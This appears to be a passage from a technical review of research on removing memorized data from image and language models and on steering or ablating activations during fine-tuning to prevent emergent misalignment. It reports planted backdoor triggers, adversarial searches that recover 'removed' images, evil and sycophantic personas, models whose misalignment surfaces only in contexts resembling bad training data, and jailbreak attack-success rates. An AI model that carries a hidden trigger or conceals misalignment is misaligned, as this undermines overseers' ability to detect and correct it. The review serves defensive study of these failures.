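When a search like this ran long enough, the model produced almost perfect copies of photographs that it had never memorized, so a copy alone does not prove memorization. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited the search to a tenth of the steps needed to produce those copies. With that limit, the search produced copies of no more than 2% of the images that the model had not memorized.

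They tested Chavhan's subspace pruning and NeMo, which prunes neurons in the cross-attention layers. Several of them had helped develop NeMo. An image counted as still memorized if at least one of ten attempts scored above 0.7 on a measure of copying. The table covers images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces almost pixel for pixel. A lower FID means better image quality.

| Model | Copied from original prompts (%) | Copied from searched inputs (%) | FID |
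|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98 | not given | 14.4 |
| NeMo | 20 | 99 | 15.2 |
| Subspace pruning | 0 | 73 | 16.9 |

Pruning had mostly broken the link between prompt and image, but the image was still in the model. The same happened with 32 images in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where inputs found by search produced copies of all 32 after NeMo and 53% after subspace pruning. Newer image generators probably memorize less, because their developers remove more duplicates from the training data. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts, so most of the evidence comes from it.

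Pruning more weights did remove the images, at a price:

| Weights pruned (%) | Copied from searched inputs (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 54 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 32 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 37.3 |

At 10%, the model also followed related prompts less well, such as paraphrased captions of the removed images. The weights that helped reproduce a portrait of a woman, for instance, also helped draw women in general.

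### How local memorization is

Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for locality in the text embeddings, activations and weights, and concluded that memorization is not local.

They took one memorized image and searched for embeddings that generate it, starting from 100 random points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points. Blocking the original prompt and its neighbors therefore leaves many other embeddings that still generate the image.

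The activations for these 100 embeddings differed about as much as the activations for 100 prompts that lead to different memorized images. This result is less informative for the layers that NeMo prunes, because their activations are a matrix multiplied by the embedding, so different embeddings almost always give different activations, whatever the image. The feed-forward layers are a better test, and their activations were slightly more alike for the single image than for the different images.

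For the weights, they ran both pruning methods on pairs of these embeddings and divided the number of weights selected for both embeddings by the number selected for at least one. If a method selects weights 1, 2 and 3 for one embedding and weights 2, 3 and 4 for the other, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. With subspace pruning, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was above 0.8 in most layers, but largely because NeMo selected nothing in some of them, which counted as perfect agreement. With both methods, the weights selected for inputs for the same image overlapped about as much as those selected for prompts for different images.

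Even an overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. Chavhan and colleagues had seen heavy overlap between different sets of prompts and took it as evidence of a shared subspace. The two findings are consistent if the method selects weights that matter for memorized images in general, or weights that are large, since a weight's size is part of its score. In that case, the method never found where the model stores a particular image. This is good evidence against these two methods, but weaker evidence that no small set of weights stores a particular image.

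### Fine-tuning on the inputs that still work

Kowalczuk and colleagues then used their search to build a better removal method, adversarial fine-tuning. Each pass over the memorized images has three parts:

1. Search for an input that still makes the model copy the image.
2. Train all the model's weights to respond to that input with a similar picture that is not a copy.
3. Train on ordinary images with their captions as well, to preserve the model's other abilities.

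The similar pictures came from a model pruned with NeMo, so pruning was still useful for making training data. After five passes, inputs found by search made the model copy only 2% of the images. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Removing 112 images took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Other measures of image quality were less favorable. An automated judge trained on human preferences ranked images from five versions of the model, with 1 as the best rank. The unmodified model averaged 2.61, NeMo 2.97, adversarial fine-tuning 3.19 and subspace pruning 3.49. The fifth version was the fine-tuned model after one more pass of training on 80,000 ordinary images, which improved its average rank to 2.74.

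### Adversarial data or gradient training

The advantage over pruning could come from the searched inputs or from gradient training itself. Results from other methods help to separate the two. The table gives the percentage of images that the model still copied from searched inputs:

| Kind of change | Without searched inputs | With searched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 73 (subspace), 99 (NeMo) | 99 (NeMo, five rounds) |
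| Fine-tuning | 98 (ESD), 97 (Concept Ablation), 39 (SISS) | 2 |

Concept Ablation erases concepts, like ESD, while SISS trains a model away from one specific image. Gradient training isn't enough, since ESD did no better than pruning. ESD had seemed to work with the original prompts, leaving copies of only 11% of the images. SISS did much better, and its 39% includes nine images the researchers couldn't process because they had no suitable training data.

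Pruning for inputs found by search wasn't enough either. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time pruning for the inputs that had still produced the memorized images, and new searches still found inputs that worked for 99% of the images. But NeMo prunes only one kind of layer, and in later rounds it sometimes found nothing to prune. They did not try the same procedure with subspace pruning, which had worked better initially.

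Even training on searched inputs did not always remove memorized images. When Kowalczuk and colleagues trained only LoRA additions, searches could still recover the images after 50 passes. Removal seems to have required both using searched inputs and training all the weights.

Longer searches during training also reduced copying. After five passes, the model still copied 12% of the images when trained with half as many search steps, compared with 2% at the normal length and 1% at double the length. When the test used a double-length search from random starting points, the copying rate was 29% for the model trained with normal-length searches and 5% for the one trained with longer searches. (A search of that length, started from the captions, also produced copies of 8% of images that the model had never memorized.) The removal is therefore most reliable against searches no stronger than those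 in training. UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack on erased concepts from the previous section, recovered nothing from either the fine-tuned model or the pruned ones, so it does little to show which removal method is better.

Image quality depended on including ordinary images in the training data. Without them, five passes of fine-tuning removed every copy but raised FID to 31.0, which is worse than the FID after pruning 5% of the weights. As with CANS and ROME, much of the difference in side effects comes from whether a method protects ordinary behavior.

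### Seventeen ways to remove memorized text

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison for language models. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues count a training passage as memorized if the model, given the beginning and always picking the most probable next token, completes the passage word for word. They compared three regularization methods, which discourage memorization during the original training, with three kinds of fine-tuning and eleven methods that remove neurons or weights.

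Most of the tests used very small models, with fewer than 10 million weights, trained on number sequences or Wikipedia. The researchers planted passages with random changes for the models to memorize, as well as a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model repeat a single token. Regularization was slow, and in three of the four settings, none of the three methods prevented memorization without ruining the model. Here are some other results for a four-layer Wikipedia model, where lower perplexity is better.

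| Method | Changed passages memorized (%) | Perplexity | Backdoors memorized (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 56.9 | 100 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all the clean data | 0 | 51.8 | 0 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected passages only | 0 | 74.8 | 0 | 79.9 |
| Removing neurons by activation | 0 | 58.9 | 100 | 63.2 |
| Subnet | 0 | 60.4 | 96.8 | 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0 | 57.2 | 0 | 71.9 |

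Subnet and BalancedSubnet use gradient descent to train a mask that determines which weights are kept and which are set to zero. BalancedSubnet also adds a penalty for removing weights that matter for other text. Two other methods, Greedy and Durable, use gradients to select which weights to remove but don't train a mask.

Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend BalancedSubnet over fine-tuning because fine-tuning takes too long. Fine-tuning on all the clean data took about an hour, compared with 2 to 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet, but it removed all the memorized text and left the model better at predicting text than before. Fine-tuning on only the corrected passages took seconds but did more damage, which again shows how much the choice of data matters.

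They did not repeat the fine-tuning on larger models, where it would cost far more. For the removal methods, they used two Pythia models with known memorized passages:

| Method | Pythia 2.8B: memorized (%) | Perplexity | Pythia 6.9B: memorized (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 22.0 | 89.3 | 19.5 |
| Greedy | 4.4 | 32.4 | 1.4 | 34.6 |
| Durable | 6.9 | 35.5 | 6.1 | 33.1 |
| Subnet | 9.9 | 30.1 | 3.2 | 29.4 |
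| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 22.7 |

Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed similar amounts of memorized text, but BalancedSubnet raised perplexity much less. Both train a mask by gradient descent, so the difference comes from BalancedSubnet's penalty, which protects other text.

### Removing what few texts use

A developer rarely has a complete list of what a model has memorized, so a removal method should also cover unlisted passages. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that doesn't require training a mask. It uses curvature, which describes how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in some direction. Some directions are very sharply curved for a single memorized passage but almost flat when averaged over many texts. Suppose a direction that every text uses has a curvature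 of 1 for each of 100 texts, and a direction for one memorized passage has a curvature of 20 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.2, so removing the flattest directions should mainly remove memorized material.

To estimate the average curvature for a matrix W, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. They recorded the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output, and found the main directions of each, v₁, v₂, … and u₁, u₂, …, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, … and λ₁, λ₂, …. The matrix is then a sum of rank-one terms:

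W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of each term is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps only the highest-curvature terms needed to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, here 60%, and deletes the others. For example, if the λ's are 4 and 1 and the μ's are 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first term makes up 60% of that total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three.

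They edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B and compared the result with BalancedSubnet, which they trained on 500 memorized passages from the model's training data. They tested both on 500 other passages from the same source and on 512 famous quotations. They also tried deleting the terms with the smallest singular values, which requires no text at all. The table shows how often the model still recited the text exactly:

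| Method | Other passages (%) | Quotations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Smallest singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

At similar perplexity, the two edits without a trained mask generalized far better to quotations than BalancedSubnet did. The gap was smaller in the 1B model, with 57.0% for BalancedSubnet and 27.7% for the curvature edit. The edits still depended partly on memorized examples, because Merullo and colleagues used some to choose which layers to edit.

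Whether forgetting the quotations is a success depends on the goal. Sakarvadia and colleagues list exact quotations among the things a model may rightly memorize, and a developer removing private data might want to keep them. BalancedSubnet also kept the model closer to its original ranking of likely next tokens, but the edited model often produced nonsense when given the start of a memorized passage.

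The curvature edit had a clear pattern of side effects. These are the scores after the edit, as a percentage of the original model's:

| Kind of task | Score retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |

In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit most damaged recall of facts that rarely appear in text, and accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Perplexity alone would not have revealed these losses. Arithmetic and rare facts seem to rely on directions that few texts use, so the edit removes them together with the memorized passages.

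The same edit did no such harm in an image classifier trained on some false labels. It cut the share of false labels that the classifier repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Other prompts and other items

Both the image and text studies show that a removal can look complete on the inputs used to develop it but fail on others. These can be new inputs for the same items or inputs for items outside the original set, and a method can work on one kind and fail on the other.

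Subspace pruning generalized well to other images. When Kowalczuk and colleagues chose the weights to prune with only ten prompts, the model copied just 1% of the images from their original prompts, but inputs found by search brought back 71%. BalancedSubnet failed to suppress most of the quotations, but it held up slightly better than the curvature edit when Merullo and colleagues shifted the point at which a prompt began. The average length of exactly recited text rose from 4.6 to 9.8 tokens with BalancedSubnet and from 6.6 to 13.3 with the curvature edit. With two older methods, it had reached about 35 tokens in a similar test.

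Shifting a prompt is a much weaker test than searching through embeddings, so the edited language models may still hold more memorized text than these figures suggest. The results for the adversarially fine-tuned image model cover only memorized images used in that fine-tuning, so its 2% and the curvature edit's 16.1% measure different things. The best removal method in the image study used gradient training, but on the quotations an edit without gradient training beat a mask trained by gradient descent.

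There is also little evidence on durability. After the extra training on 80,000 ordinary images, the fine-tuned image model copied 3% of the removed images, but that training was gentle and unrelated to those images. Merullo and colleagues did not train their edited models further, and they expect that doing so could bring memorized text back.

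## Steering and ablation used during fine-tuning

Removing something a model has already learned is difficult, so it may be easier to control what it learns. Developers can apply steering or ablation while they fine-tune a model and switch it off afterward. The finished model runs normally, but the intervention may have changed what it learned from the training examples.

Two methods from 2025 modify a model's activations during fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted direction from the activations, while preventative steering adds such a direction.

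### Training with a concept removed

Developers can correct bad generalization by changing the training data, but only if they know how the model misbehaves. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, designed CAFT to work without examples of the misbehavior:

1. Find directions in the activations that represent concepts the model should not use for the task.
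2. Fine-tune the model on the original data while ablating these directions.
3. Run the fine-tuned model without the ablation.

The researchers found the directions either with a sparse autoencoder or by fine-tuning a model normally and taking the main directions in which its activations changed. They then read texts that strongly activated each direction and picked out the unwanted directions. For insecure code, some of these responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

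CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. The improvement did not come from learning less overall, because models trained normally on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability.

The other tests used misleading cues that were present in all the training data. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in training the correct pronoun always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In another, each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to ignore one of them. Casademunt and colleagues then tested the models on examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Normal fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most versions of the two-question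 task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Both the cue and the right rule fit the training data, so the improvement must have come from the ablation.

CAFT's effectiveness depends on the directions it removes. It failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate directions for such similar concepts. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that CAFT requires separate work on each model and that its developers had tried it against emergent misalignment on only two models.

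In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B, ablating a single direction taken from misaligned answers. After LoRA training on insecure code, 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75% without ablation and 4.4% when they ablated a random direction.

With openly harmful training data, the unwanted behavior is harder to separate from the task. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions. Ablating these directions while training on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, whereas ablating random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model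 also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained to give, perhaps because giving reckless advice on one topic is itself a form of recklessness.

The timing mattered as well. When Nadaf ablated the same directions in a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only 36%.

### Training with the unwanted trait added

Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of a persona vector to the model's activations. Persona vectors are the differences of means that served as a baseline in the sycophancy experiments. To compute one, they have the model answer questions under system prompts that call for a trait and others that call for its opposite, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit.

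A made-up example shows why steering a model toward a trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the original model's activations measure 0 along the trait's direction, and a value of 5 fits the training data best. Normal training changes the weights until the activations reach 5. If steering adds 5, the weights don't need to change, and the activations return to 0 when the steering stops. If steering adds 7, training changes the weights to contribute −2, so the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. If steering subtracts 2, training changes the weights to contribute 7, and the trait becomes stronger than after normal training.

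Experiments support both of the less obvious predictions. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers expressing an "evil" persona. The model's own activations along the evil vector were 7.0 lower than the original model's after preventative steering, but 5.7 higher after normal fine-tuning. Preventative steering also greatly reduced the trait in models that already had it.

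Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice. Subtracting the misalignment direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.2% to 28.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. Random vectors of the same length did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a direction is not a general remedy. However, Nadaf points out that subtracting a fixed vector, as this experiment did, is different from ablation. Nadaf's ablation prevented misalignment from harmful advice, although that experiment used LoRA rather than training all the weights.

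### Steering during training or afterward

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with steering afterward at settings that had the same effect on the target behavior. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Learning such facts also makes a model hallucinate more, possibly because a new fact and an invented one look alike to the model. They then increased the strength of each kind of steering until the hallucination score was back to its original level of about 20 out of 100:

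| Intervention | Strength | New facts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 6 |
| Normal fine-tuning | none | 93 |
| Fine-tuning, then steering | 2.0 | 37 |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79 |

Steering after fine-tuning also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering left it largely unchanged. One likely reason is that steering after fine-tuning disturbs every answer, including correct ones, whereas a model trained with preventative steering runs without the steering vector.

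Preventative steering also did little harm when the training data was clean. When Chen and Arditi used it while training on correct medical answers, MMLU accuracy barely changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero.

But MMLU doesn't measure whether steering also stops the model from learning other things in the training data. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training answers entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still pick up. After normal training, 99.4% of its text was in capitals. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 cut the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 out of 100, but it also cut the use of capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering almost completely blocked both the evil persona and the capitals.

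The method also works better for some traits than for others. In the same model, steering with a hallucination vector at one layer lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts instead of hallucinated answers. Either difference could explain their better result.

The trait might also remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that three other remedies for emergent misalignment (diluting the bad data, training on good data afterward, and using special prompts during training) can leave models that misbehave only in contexts resembling the bad data. The study did not test CAFT or preventative steering. But Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil expression remaining after preventative steering disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so a test with a different prompt could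 miss it.

### Changed activations or changed gradients

CAFT and preventative steering may be more similar than they look. If a model's activation along the misalignment direction is normally −2, ablation sets it to 0. That is the same as adding 2, so ablation can act as preventative steering. Unlike steering, ablation also stops gradients from flowing through the removed directions.

Casademunt and colleagues tested ablating only the activations and ablating only the gradients in each of their two models. They also tried replacing the ablation with a fixed vector, which was either the average change that ablation had made to the activations or the opposite of that change, scaled up three to five times.

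| Test | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed activations only | Slightly worse than CAFT | No benefit |
| Changed gradients only | Did not work | Most of CAFT's benefit |
| Fixed vector that worked | Same direction as the ablation's average change | Opposite direction |

In the first model, CAFT seems to work as preventative steering. In the second, the ablation seems to push activations away from misalignment. According to the example above, that should make matters worse, so the benefit has to come from the gradients. Casademunt and colleagues don't know why the two models differ.

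Grant and colleagues studied the gradients in preventative steering. Without steering, training on evil answers initially pushed activations toward the evil vector. Adding the vector reversed that push. To find out whether the direction of the push matters, they changed it directly during a single pass through the training data, without any steering. These are the resulting evil scores:

| Gradient along the evil vector | Evil training data | Normal training data |
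|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Always away from evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Always toward evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

Reversing the gradient along this one vector prevents the trait, but removing it has almost no effect, presumably because the model can learn the trait through other directions. CAFT removes several directions, chosen because normal training had changed them, which may be why removing gradients worked in one of its models. Nadaf tried something similar with weight gradients and found no benefit (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7%), though that experiment trained fewer matrices than the successful ablation.

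The gradient also only partly explains preventative steering. When Grant and colleagues steered the model but removed the gradient along the vector, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, far below the 90 without steering.

### Effects on harmful compliance

Early tests of preventative steering measured general ability but not whether the models still refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while steering one layer at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, at strengths of 0 and 3, and the percentage of the trait that remained at a strength of 3.

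| Trait and model | Attack success | Trait expression at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

Steering with the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Stronger steering was not always safer, since attack success in Llama was lowest at a strength of 2.25 (14.5%) and rose at higher strengths.

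With the sycophancy vector, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful answers, fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often, but XSTest compliance fell. Any one of these tests alone would have been misleading. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, and coherence did not decline, so neither measure would have revealed the changes in safety.

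The large safety gains with hallucination may be mainly because steering prevented damage from the training data. Without steering, training on hallucinated answers had left the models much easier to attack than training on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this particular vector. They can't say whether steering after training would have been safer, because they tried that only on the original models and did not measure its effect on refusals.

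### Fine-tuning that amounts to a steering vector

Preventative steering is based on the assumption that a fixed vector can replace part of what fine-tuning would teach. Sometimes a vector can replace nearly all of it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw conclusions from facts scattered across their training data. In one task, a model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then has to name the city and answer questions about it. In another, it learns to choose risky or safe options, then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

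Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Within each task, nearly all these vectors lay along the same line, although LoRA could have used up to 64 different directions.

Vectors along one line can still differ in length, as they did in the first section's toy model, so this finding doesn't show that LoRA adds the same vector every time. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged LoRA's vectors and added the average to the original model as a fixed vector. This produced the same kind of generalization as LoRA, but less reliably. Fixed vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks where LoRA generalized.

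The equivalence has limits even here. For the city task, the researchers added the vector only at the city's code name rather than at every token. The vectors also depended on training. Those for the task of learning mathematical functions had little in common with the difference between average activations on a function's real name and on its code name. Retraining from a different random start also gave quite different vectors.

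*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match between the effect of fine-tuning and a training-free vector. In subliminal learning, one copy of a model, the teacher, has a system prompt such as "You love cats" and writes sequences of numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on these numbers and also comes to prefer cats. The training-free vector is the average change that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the new preference.

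Steering with the teacher's vector also predicted which preferences a student could learn. For the four animals where steering produced no preference, students never learned one from the numbers. Students learned the vector less strongly and less consistently when all their weights were trained, and they picked up the preference only with LoRA. Even with LoRA, the preference did not transfer under plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. It did transfer with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately.

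### Translating a weight change into a vector

First-order steering, the method from Kunda and colleagues described in the section on sycophancy, allows a more direct test of how much of a fine-tune a fixed vector can reproduce. Multiply a LoRA update by a strength s, and let h(x, s) be the resulting activation for input x. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the activation changes at s = 0. The steering vector is the average of g(x) over many inputs.

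This involves two approximations. First, it assumes that the activation changes in proportion to s. If the true change is s + s², the formula is off by only 0.01 at s = 0.1, but at s = 1 it predicts half the true change. Kunda and colleagues prove that this error is at most proportional to s² and to how sharply the activation's response curves. Second, averaging assumes that g(x) is similar for all inputs. The translation is therefore good when the weight change is small, its effect grows steadily and it affects most inputs alike. (Going the other way can be exact, since directional ablation can be written into the weights.)

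Kunda and colleagues fine-tuned three models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic, sophisticated language, and applied these changes singly and in combination. A classifier checked how often each behavior appeared when intended, in percent:

| Behavior | Weight changes, all layers | First-order steering, one layer | CAA, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 74.2 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
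| Bullet points | 94.3 | 63.5 | 42.9 |
| Sophisticated language | 66.1 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| Average | 78.2 | 42.6 | 27.4 |

Vectors derived from fine-tuning did better than CAA but had only a little over half the effect of the weight changes. Part of this gap comes from steering a single layer. Performance dropped most for analogies, which must be tailored to each question, so adding the same vector every time may suit them less than it suits bullet points. Adding a trained correction that reduced both approximation errors raised the steering average from 42.6% to 46.4%, which is some evidence that the approximations also contribute to the gap.

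### Same data and gradient descent, different generalization

Different ways of fine-tuning on the same examples can generalize differently, which suggests that gradient training does not by itself determine how far a behavior spreads. Drake and Eberstadt found that after LoRA training on insecure code, 3.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training all the weights. The two runs also used different learning rates, so the number of trained weights may not explain the whole difference. With bad medical advice, the rates were much closer, at 25.1% for LoRA and 22.1% for training all the weights.

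Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that LoRA has little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it relies on a misaligned persona that the model already represents, while training all the weights allows a narrower solution. They suggest that bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, so its effect generalizes with either method. However, their direct measure of how close the data are to misalignment was weak.

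A single vector also accounts for less of the misalignment when all the weights are trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction at the most effective layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, so about half of them did not depend on that direction at those layers. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest rank-one components of the weight change, misalignment returned gradually as they included more. The behavior was spread over many directions, which may also be why weight steering generalized further than persona vectors in the sycophancy experiments.

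Wang and colleagues also found that training LoRA on a single layer let the model infer functions and, to some extent, cities from scattered facts, but training it on every layer almost never did, probably because the model memorized the examples instead. A fixed vector, also trained by gradient descent, generalized where the all-layer LoRA did not.
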